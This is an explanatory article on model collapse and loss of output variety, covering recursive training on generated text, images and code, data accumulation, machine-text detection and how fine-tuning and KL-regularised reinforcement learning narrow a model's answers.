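In a typical run with 100 samples per generation, the log-variance falls by about 0.01 each generation, so the variance halves after about 69 generations. Runs differ widely, however. After 69 generations, more than a quarter would still have a variance above the original, but after 690, only about 3% would.

To see what this does to the loss, take a model with variance v and measure it on data with variance s and the same mean. Its expected loss is

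loss = ½ ln(2πv) + s/(2v)

On the model's own data, s = v, so the second term is always ½. Halving the variance lowers the first term, and therefore the best achievable training loss, by ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats. On the original data, s is still 1, so halving v from 1 to ½ also raises the second term from 0.5 to 1, and the loss rises by 0.5 − 0.347 = 0.153 nats. The table continues the calculation.

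| Variance of the model | Best loss on its own data | Loss on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| 1/2 | 1.072 | 1.572 |
| 1/4 | 0.726 | 2.226 |
| 1/8 | 0.379 | 3.879 |

The models' training data were getting easier to predict, but a developer who saw only the middle column would conclude that the models were improving. By the time the variance has halved, the share of outputs more than two original standard deviations from the mean has fallen from 4.6% to 0.5%.

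The mean also changes. If it has moved by half an original standard deviation by the time the variance has halved, the shift adds another 0.25 nats to the loss on the original data. The shift doesn't affect the loss on the model's own data, because those data have moved with the mean.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sample size, the variance eventually reaches zero with probability 1. They also prove that the expected distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit. They measure that distance as the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which in one dimension is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

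Schaeffer and colleagues object that the vanishing variance does not cause the growing distance. A distribution with no spread is still a finite distance from the original, so the unbounded growth must come from the mean, which follows a random walk. They say the variance's contribution goes to zero, when it actually approaches a constant, but their objection holds. The theorem therefore describes two separate kinds of damage, and its infinite error is not evidence that losing rare events is catastrophic.

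In a typical run, the mean eventually stops wandering. It moves in steps proportional to the current standard deviation, so the steps shrink as the variance shrinks. The wandering averaged over all runs keeps growing because the variance stays large in a few of them. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, find the same contrast in the variance when the mean is known. The probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1, but its expected squared error grows without limit. After 100 generations with 100 samples each, that error is about 6.2 times the square of the original variance.

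Slightly more complicated models also lose their original shape. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2024 study, repeatedly retrained a model of two clusters on 1,000 samples at a time. After 50 generations the model no longer matched the original data, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point. The preprint also tested a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, on handwritten digits. After 20 generations its output looked like a blend of all the digits.

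### An experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues ran their main language test with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model on the real articles, which lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using beam search with a width of 5. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a set as large as the original, and had it continue the real blocks again. They repeated this for nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

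In one version, the models trained for five passes over the data and saw no original text after the first generation. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity on the real test articles rose by 20 to 28 points, which would put it at about 54 to 62. Held-out loss therefore rose by 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. The models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, so they had learned part of the task from the generated text. In the other version, the models trained for ten passes, and each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text. The damage was minor, and perplexity stayed below about 42.

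The generated text also changed over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which had trained on real articles, to measure the perplexity of each generated sequence. Over the generations, more and more sequences had low perplexity, meaning that the first model assigned them high probability. Later generations also produced a few sequences that the first model would almost never have produced, which gave the distribution of perplexities a longer tail.

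One prompt came from an article on medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a slightly confused passage about revival architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of more than 20 languages, and the ninth wrote about populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The study shows that held-out loss rose, but it does not include training loss by generation. The growing share of probable text suggests that the training data became easier to predict, but the strange sequences would have raised the average loss. *ForTIFAI* (2025) provides some indirect support for a lower training loss. It found that a fine-tuned model was much more confident on text it had generated than on unseen text, while the base model was about equally confident on both.

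### How strong is the evidence from language models?

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the perplexity in this experiment rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. If the first model's perplexity was 34, it levelled off between about 38 and 51. The figure of 20 to 28 points is consistent with this only if it describes the generations with the highest perplexity. The models got worse but did not approach a complete breakdown within nine generations. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the result counts as collapse mainly because the later models wrote sequences that did not resemble the original data.

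*A Tale of Tails* (2024) notes that beam search favours low-perplexity text, which may also explain part of the drift. As in the temperature example, using such a decoder repeatedly would narrow the data even if every model learned perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from finite samples, and the rate of narrowing may differ for text generated by random sampling.

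Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was responsible, since beam search is prone to loops. When they penalised repeated phrases, the models had to choose less probable continuations, and the next generations did even worse, with perplexity double that of the original experiment. Repetition alone does not seem to explain the damage, although this is a rough test because the penalty itself distorts the text.

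Seddik and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that avoids some of these problems. They trained a small GPT-2-style model to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 65. They treated this model as the source of the "real" data and trained each successor with the same design and settings. The successors could in principle match the source, so limited expressiveness should have had little effect. When each generation trained only on its predecessor's text, its predictions moved steadily further from those of the first successor, and the validation loss showed signs of overfitting. The predictions stayed stable when the researchers mixed in original data.

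### Falling perplexity and less varied writing

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a published record of falling loss. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of OPT over six generations on three writing tasks: summarising news articles, completing abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from a short prompt. The first model trained on human text, and each later one trained on text generated by its predecessor. Every generation started from the same base model and made five passes over its training data.

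Variety in wording is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct in text of a fixed length. Variety in sentence structure is the average distance between diagrams of the sentences' grammar. Variety in meaning is the average distance between numerical representations of what each sentence says. Higher numbers mean more variety, and scores are comparable only within a column and task.

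| Task | Text | Perplexity | Wording | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Human | – | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| News summaries | Generation 1 | 12.5 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| News summaries | Generation 6 | 2.48 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Human | – | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| Scientific abstracts | Generation 1 | 13.4 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| Scientific abstracts | Generation 6 | 2.17 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
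| Stories | Human | – | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Stories | Generation 1 | 14.1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Stories | Generation 6 | 2.70 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

On stories, perplexity fell from 14.1 to 2.70, a drop in loss from 2.65 to 0.99 nats per token. Guo and colleagues do not specify exactly which text they measured it on. But they introduce perplexity as a check on how well each model fits its training data, and most of the fall came at the second generation, the first to train on generated text. Both facts suggest that they measured each model on the kind of text it was trained on. If so, the training task became much easier as the writing became less varied. If measured on human text, the perplexity of later models would probably have risen.

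The variety of meaning changed little, but Guo and colleagues found that the sentences in a text fitted together less well. A typical fault was the overuse of links in abstracts. Papers in this field often link to their code or data, and the models exaggerated this pattern. By the fifth generation, a single abstract could contain several consecutive links that interrupted the description of the research.

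Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in the most creative task. Their figures for sentence structure support this, with stories losing 54% of their variety between the first and sixth generations, slightly more than news summaries. But stories lost the least variety in wording, at 13%, compared with 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. The tasks are also hard to compare because each had its own sampling settings. Stories used a temperature of 0.7, while news summaries used 0.3 and a much stricter cutoff, so some of the decline in the summaries may come from the sampling settings rather than the task.

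### From new images to copies

Image models can lose variety in a way that variance does not capture. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained one on up to 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cats and trucks. They then generated the same number of images, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process.

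In the early generations, the models produced new images that looked little like any in their training sets, but later models only copied their training images. Shi and colleagues measured this change with a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated image to the most similar training image. The score fell almost exponentially over the generations, though more slowly with larger datasets. Models that started with only 1,024 images memorised them from the first generation.

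Shi and colleagues propose that later models memorised more because their training images contained less and less information. Every training set in a run was the same size, so a shortage of images could not be the cause. The researchers estimated the entropy of each training set from the distance between every image and its nearest neighbour, and this estimate fell steadily. The images were gathering into many tight clusters, although the clusters together still covered much the same range. A narrowing bell curve is therefore an incomplete picture, because the data could lose entropy while keeping their overall spread.

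Across dataset sizes and generations, the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the model's generalisation score. The correlation for variance was much weaker. Shi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that falling entropy drives the shift to memorisation.

However, the two quantities would probably be highly correlated even without copying, because both depend on distances between similar images. If the training images lie in tight clusters, even a completely new sample from the same distribution will be close to one of them and get a low generalisation score. The side-by-side images are better evidence of memorisation because they show later models reproducing particular training images.

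Shi and colleagues report that entropy fell, but they don't report the training loss for each generation. A diffusion model's training loss measures how well it predicts the noise in an image, rather than the average surprise that a language model minimises. Noise should still be easier to identify when the clean images lie in tight clusters, so the training loss probably fell too. They don't establish why the entropy fell, but suggest that finite datasets, errors in training and sampling, and the model's own biases could all contribute.

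Counting how often each category appears can miss this kind of damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ran a similar loop on small pictures of clothing and accessories, and deliberately added noise to some of the generated data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed pictures of other items into the bag category and moved real-looking bags away from its centre.

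## When does training on generated data not lead to collapse?

Training on generated data is much less likely to cause collapse if developers retain the original data, keep adding human data, or mix in generated text that stays close to human sources. Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition, and a model can lose rare content even when its average loss barely changes.

### Eight definitions

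Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Many of the papers never state a definition, and some use several. In the table, "real data" means data from the original distribution.

| Definition | What counts as collapse | Family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A catastrophic rise in loss on real data | Loss on real data |
| 2 | Any rise in that loss, compared with training on real data alone | Loss on real data |
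| 3 | A loss on real data that grows without limit over the generations | Loss on real data |
| 4 | Variance that shrinks towards zero | Shape of the distribution |
| 5 | A change in how fast the model improves with more data | Value of more data |
| 6 | Whole kinds of data that vanish or blur together | Shape of the distribution |
| 7 | The loss of rare data | Shape of the distribution |
| 8 | Outputs unlike anything in the real data | Shape of the distribution |

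None of these definitions refers to training loss. In the bell-curve example, the best achievable training loss fell in a typical run while the model met definitions 3, 4 and 7.

Two groups disagreed about one result because they used different definitions of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces plus a growing set of generated ones. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones. The FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued from the same chart that the models had avoided it. The first claim is correct under definition 2 and the second under definition 3.

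### Keeping the old data

Early studies usually replaced the data at each step, training each model only on its predecessor's output. Schaeffer and colleagues call this highly unrealistic, because the existing data on the internet is still there after a model is trained. If developers accumulate data instead, they add each new batch to the real data and all the earlier batches. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the loss on real data grew without limit under replacement but not under accumulation.

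The simplest case is estimating the mean of a bell curve with a known variance σ². The first model averages n real samples, so its squared error is σ²/n on average. Each later batch of n samples is centred on the current model's mean and adds a new random error of the same size. Under replacement, the next model takes on that error in full. Under accumulation, the k-th model averages k batches, so the new error is divided by k and its square by k². After m models, the expected squared errors are

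replacing: (1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1) × σ²/n = m × σ²/n

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²) × σ²/n < 1.65 × σ²/n

The sum in the second line approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, so however long the loop runs, the damage is no worse than losing 39% of the original sample. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends this result from the bell curve to a broad class of standard distributions. The error stays bounded even though the real share of the data shrinks toward zero and is only 1% after 100 batches. But the model stays worse than one trained on the real sample alone, so this is still collapse under definition 2.

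Accumulating data also keeps the variance from shrinking much. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove that if the loop starts with 100 real samples, the fitted variance is on average never more than 2% too low, and its expected error stays bounded. When each generation's data replaced the last, with the same sample size, the variance typically halved in about 69 generations. With accumulation, the training loss is therefore much less able to fall just because the data have become less varied.

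*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives conditions under which accumulation prevents collapse for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters with the lowest training loss. Different parameters must give different distributions, and all the models must be able to produce the same set of outputs. Log-probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry information about every parameter. If the batches are large enough, then with high probability every model's KL divergence from the real distribution is at most a constant divided by n. The required batch size grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

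Without these conditions, keeping all the data may not prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir construct families of distributions that maximum likelihood learns correctly from real data, but that lead to collapse when each model's outputs are added to the next model's training data. In one construction, the first model fits very well, but the second has a substantial chance of fitting badly, even though its training set still contains all the real data. These distributions are artificial, designed to make maximum likelihood fail. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. This is least plausible for the last condition, because many changes to a large network's parameters barely affect its predictions.

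### Adding new human data

A developer who collects new web pages usually gets human and generated text mixed together. Turgeman and Tirer study a loop in which every batch is such a mixture, the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, and all old data stay in the pool. For a bell curve, they prove that the model converges to the real distribution exactly when this sum is infinite:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

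With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t for batch t. If 10% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit, so the model converges. It also converges if the real share falls as slowly as 1/ln t. If the share falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite, and some error always remains.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the amount of data halves the squared error of the mean, just as it would with real data. When 75% is generated, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. At 90% it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10^15 times. In the paper's simulations with roughly 90% generated data, a pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 real ones but estimated the mean only about as accurately as 100 real samples would.

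Turgeman and Tirer also ran the loop with a diffusion model on small photographs. Whenever each batch contained some real images, the later models had a better FID than the first one, and the FID improved faster with more real images. When the batches contained only generated images, the FID never improved but stayed bounded. The theory was less accurate when a large share of each batch was generated, and in those cases the improvement eventually stopped.

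Web text comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that train on its output. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, they prove that models stay accurate if all of them learn, directly or through others, from a stable source such as human data or a model that no longer changes. This helps explain why distillation works, since the teacher stays fixed. But a model with one stable source can still lose accuracy if it also learns from an unstable one, such as a model that trains only on its own output.

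### When the samples are biased

The bell-curve proofs assume that generated data are fair samples from the model, but a decoder with a low temperature or a cutoff does not produce fair samples. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.7, replacing the old data each round raised the share of the more common of two words from 60% to 92% in five rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the data and adds a batch of the same size each round, the word's share reaches only 67% after five rounds, but it still reaches 92% after about 200 and continues towards 100%.

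Adding new human text to each batch stops the more common word's share from rising further, but doesn't remove the bias. The share settles at about 66% if half of each batch is human text, and at about 94% if a tenth is. A fixed proportion of human text is therefore enough to recover the true distribution only when the sampling is unbiased.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos measured how much the choice of decoder affects collapse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles, then ran nine generations in which each model trained only on text from the previous one. The table gives perplexity on human-written test articles.

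| Source of the training text | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers (start of the loop) | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Greedy decoding, generation 9 | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search, width 5, generation 9 | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Temperature 0.9, generation 9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50, generation 9 | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95, generation 9 | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| Pure random sampling, generation 9 | 58.6 | 14.8 |

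For SmolLM2, pure sampling raised the held-out loss by only 0.10 nats per token over the nine generations, even though the researchers replaced the training text in each one. Nucleus sampling raised it by 0.49. Much of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from beam search.

GPT-2 did worse with pure sampling than with any other random method. Its score for variety in wording rose from 95 to almost 100, compared with 89 for human text, while its text became much less like human writing. This is probably because a weaker model gives more probability to unlikely, unreliable tokens, which pure sampling passes on to the next generation.

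### The case for concern

In *Strong Model Collapse*, however, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove that in simplified regression models, collapse generally persists when real and generated data are mixed, unless the generated share shrinks to zero. They also find that collapse generally affects larger models more once the generated data differ significantly from the real data.

This result is compatible with the proof that a fixed share of real data is enough, because the two make different assumptions about the generated data. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the flaw in the generated data is fixed. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. However large the dataset gets, its average will be wrong by 0.01 standard deviations. The squared error can never fall below 0.0001 σ², which is the error from 10,000 real samples. In Turgeman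 and Tirer's loop, the generator improves as the pool grows, so its flaw shrinks.

The plateau is a change in the scaling law, which counts as collapse under definition 5. *A Tale of Tails* makes a related argument about generated text that lacks rare content. But such a change can do very little harm in practice. In the example, the error of 0.01 standard deviations raises the loss by only 0.00005 nats per sample.

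Experiments partly support the concern. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% of generated data could lead to collapse in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues consider such experiments too simple to predict what happens in large-scale pretraining.

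### Generated text in pretraining

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with three kinds of text written by a 7-billion-parameter model:

- web pages rewritten in clear, well-organised English
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages

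They measured loss on human-written text from 15 sources, so a lower loss could not come merely from easier test data.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the original web pages. But models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there was plenty of data. In a finer search, the best share of clearly rewritten text was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones.

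Training on generated textbooks alone led to a notably higher loss than training on web pages. Mixing the two worked better than using textbooks alone. With one-third textbooks, a 1-billion-parameter model overtook one trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, while a model trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. In small runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

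A rewritten page takes most of its content from a human document, but a generated textbook chapter takes little more than its topic from one. Errors and gaps in the generator's knowledge should therefore do more damage in textbooks. This probably explains much of the difference, though the experiments did not test it directly.

A larger generator didn't always produce better training data. Pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better than those from a 3-billion-parameter one. Pages from a 70-billion-parameter version were no better than the 8-billion model's, and they were consistently worse when the task was to rewrite the text clearly. Kang and colleagues suggest that less varied output or quirks of style could be the reason.

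Their comparison may overstate the benefit of generated text, because the web pages were unfiltered. Rewriting cleans up a messy page, and a developer might get some of the same benefit by selecting better pages. The advantage may also shrink as models get larger. High shares of generated text worked less well for larger models, which fits Qin and colleagues' prediction that paraphrases will be of little use for models with about 7 billion parameters or more.

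These experiments covered one round of training, so they don't test what would happen if the trained models generated the data for the next round. But they show that generated text can improve a model's predictions of human text, which rules out collapse under definition 2 for the best mixtures.

### Checking generated code

Developers can also filter generated data before training. Code is a good test case because software can check some of its properties. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models for five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, a review rule chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

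They compared three policies. Without review, every program went into training. External checks applied fixed rules, accepting a program either if it compiled or if it was long enough and not too repetitive. With a self-gate, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity or the quarter for which it scored the label "good" highest relative to "bad".

The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that passed all the tests on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ first and MBPP+ second. For the external checks and self-gates, it shows the version that scored higher on HumanEval+ after round 5.

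| Model | Before the loop | No review | External check | Self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

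Every model got much worse under every policy, including those with external checks. On MBPP+, two of the models did best with no review.

In the same study, StarCoder2's training loss without review halved from 0.201 in the first round to 0.101 in the fifth, while its HumanEval+ score fell from 16.5% to 10.4% and its MBPP+ score from 29.6% to 17.2%. With the perplexity self-gate, training loss after five rounds was only 0.012, but the scores were even lower, at 8.5% and 11.4%. That gate selects the code the model can already predict most easily, so a low loss is unsurprising and doesn't show whether the code works.

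External checks changed the training data. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 89.8% of the code accepted by the compile check counted as running, compared with 33.4% without review and 32.0% with a self-gate. These figures are probably generous, because a more detailed breakdown in the study counted programs that stopped on a missing library as passes. Only 4% of unreviewed programs in round 5 ran without any error, compared with 11% of programs from a ten-round run with the compile check. Even a program that runs can give the wrong answer, so these checks do not select directly for correctness.

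Song and colleagues prove that a self-gate can become useless. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The share of c in the accepted data is then

p(c) r(c) / Σ p(c′) r(c′)

where the sum covers every program c′ that the model might write. If the gate accepts everything with the same probability κ, this becomes κ p(c)/κ = p(c). The accepted programs have the same distribution as the unreviewed ones, so the next model learns exactly what it would have learned without a gate.

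For example, suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct. If an external test accepts 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the faulty ones, 88% of the programs it accepts are correct. A self-gate that accepts 90% of both leaves the share of correct programs at 60%, even though it rejects some programs.

The self-gates in the experiments had not clearly reached this point. They always rejected three-quarters of the candidates, and a self-gate gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The proof describes how a self-gate could fail, but these results don't show that self-gates were worse than external checks overall. An AI reviewer could work as well as an external one if its decisions stayed close enough to the external reviewer's throughout the loop.

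The loop was also severe, because each model continued training from its previous version on a small set of new programs. Almost two-thirds of StarCoder2's fall on HumanEval+ came in the first round, so some of the damage may come from intensive fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than from generated code. A control run on the same amount of human code would separate these causes. The robustness results also come from single runs, so small differences between gates may be due to chance.

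### Detecting machine-written text

Developers can instead try to filter data by origin. Drayson and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text, then used its estimates to favour human text when sampling training data. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and it improved performance when the mixture contained enough human text.

Unlike a self-gate, the detector is separate from the model whose training data it filters, so it does not automatically become less strict as that model gets worse. It also selects for human authorship rather than quality. A perfect detector would reject the rewritten pages that helped Kang and colleagues' models and accept badly written human text.

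Turgeman and Tirer calculate when detecting generated data is most valuable. If less than half of the new data is generated, the benefit of removing it all stays limited however much data the developer collects. If more than half is generated, the benefit keeps growing as the developer collects more data, and it reached a factor of about 1,000 in their simulations with 90% to 95% generated data. They also note that reliable detection is still unsolved.

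### What remains at risk

Loss is unlikely to grow without limit under current practice, because developers keep old data, add new human data and filter both. The leading AI companies already have large collections of text from before chatbots were common. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 were still falling on held-out data, which is also evidence against a general collapse.

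Rare content is at greater risk. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some of it, though they cannot predict how much or how quickly, and they warn that the loss may disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Accumulating data reduces this risk too. In the earlier example, an event occurs in 1 document in 1,000, and each batch contains 1,000 documents. Replacing the data each round raised the event's chance of disappearance from 37% after one round to 84% after ten. If the developer keeps all the data, the chance stays at 37%.

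However, keeping a rare document does not preserve its share of the data. If the decoder's cutoff removes the event from everything the models generate, after nine generated batches it accounts for only 1 document in 10,000. If a model learns this new frequency, its average loss on the original data again rises by only about 0.0014 nats per document, but its loss on the event rises from 6.9 to 9.2 nats.

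## Why does fine-tuning narrow the range of answers?

Fine-tuning makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, because it concentrates probability on the kinds of answer that appear in the examples or receive high rewards. This removes some mistakes, as developers intend, but it also removes some good answers.

Developers usually train a model in three stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference optimisation, most commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

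### Measuring variety

Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time. Three are "Time is a river" and one is "Time is a thief". The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct n-grams, or sequences of n words, divided by the total number. The answers contain 12 two-word sequences, but only 4 different ones ("time is", "is a", "a river" and "a thief"), so the score is 33%.

This measure depends only on wording. If the answers were "Time is a river", "The hours flow like water", "Our years run downstream" and "Life drifts on time's current", every two-word sequence would be different and the score would be 100%, even though all four express much the same idea.

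Embedding distance measures differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the river and thief metaphors have a similarity of 0.7. Of the six pairs among the original four answers, three have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 0.3, so the average is 0.15.

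The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different answers, which for four answers ranges from 1 if they are identical to 4 if they are unrelated. Like perplexity, it is the exponential of an entropy, in this case the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix after the matrix is divided by the number of answers. If the two metaphors had nothing in common, their shares of 3/4 and 1/4 would give an entropy of 0.56 nats and a score of 1.75. With a similarity of 0.7, they count as partly the same answer, and the score falls to 1.41.

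For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. Model B has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 40%, but its pass@16 is 99.97%. Model A is better for someone who wants one answer, and model B for someone who can check 16.

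### Examples from few sources

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the variety of its examples. If the examples contain only a few of the ways people would answer, the model can lower its training loss by answering only in those ways. Held-out loss would not reveal the narrowing if the held-out examples came from the same source.

Many datasets have only one example answer per question. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that the loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Real models don't reach this, but each further pass over the examples pushes them towards it.

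### How slight preferences grow

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a near certainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices and then optimises the language model against it. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. The ideal result is the formula given earlier for preference training:

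tuned probability ∝ earlier probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the tuned model chooses A over B 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it chooses A 98% of the time.

Dierking and colleagues warn that this process can turn a slight majority view into a model's only view. Similarly, if raters slightly preferred familiar phrasing, the model would learn to use only that phrasing. DPO has the same optimal solution, although it doesn't use a separate reward model.

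### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training would often produce narrow answers, because the best solution to the training objective is itself narrow. Applying the formula to two answers and dividing gives

tuned P(A)/tuned P(B) = earlier P(A)/earlier P(B) × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

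Consider a maths problem with two correct solutions, each with a reward of 1, and wrong answers with a reward of 0. Before training, the model gives solution A a probability of 0.30, solution B 0.02 and the wrong answers 0.68. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of each correct solution by e^10, or about 22,000. Solution A ends up with 94% of the probability, solution B with 6% and the wrong answers with 0.01%. A is still 15 times as likely as B, and changing β would not alter that ratio because their rewards are equal.

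Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, A becomes about 10^43 times as likely, so the model almost never produces B.

If the less likely answer has the higher reward, one value of β makes the two equally likely. For starting probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 and rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, that value is 0.037. With a larger β, the answer that was already common remains more likely, and with a smaller one, the answer with the higher reward becomes more likely. A single value is unlikely to make many answers equally likely.

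*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability before training keeps some afterwards. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be so small, such as 10^−43, that no user will ever see the answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. This fits the formula, since a stronger penalty preserves more variety but also leaves more probability on low-scoring answers.

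When correct answers earn equal rewards, as in the maths example, the ideal solution removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions as before. Rare correct answers stay rare relative to the others but don't become rarer, so the phrase "designed to mode collapse" makes this result sound more alarming than it is.

Actual training can narrow the answers more than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The ideal solution would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it does not explain why any run would settle on 2. Chance may be responsible, because a number that happens to come up more often early in training also gets reinforced more often.

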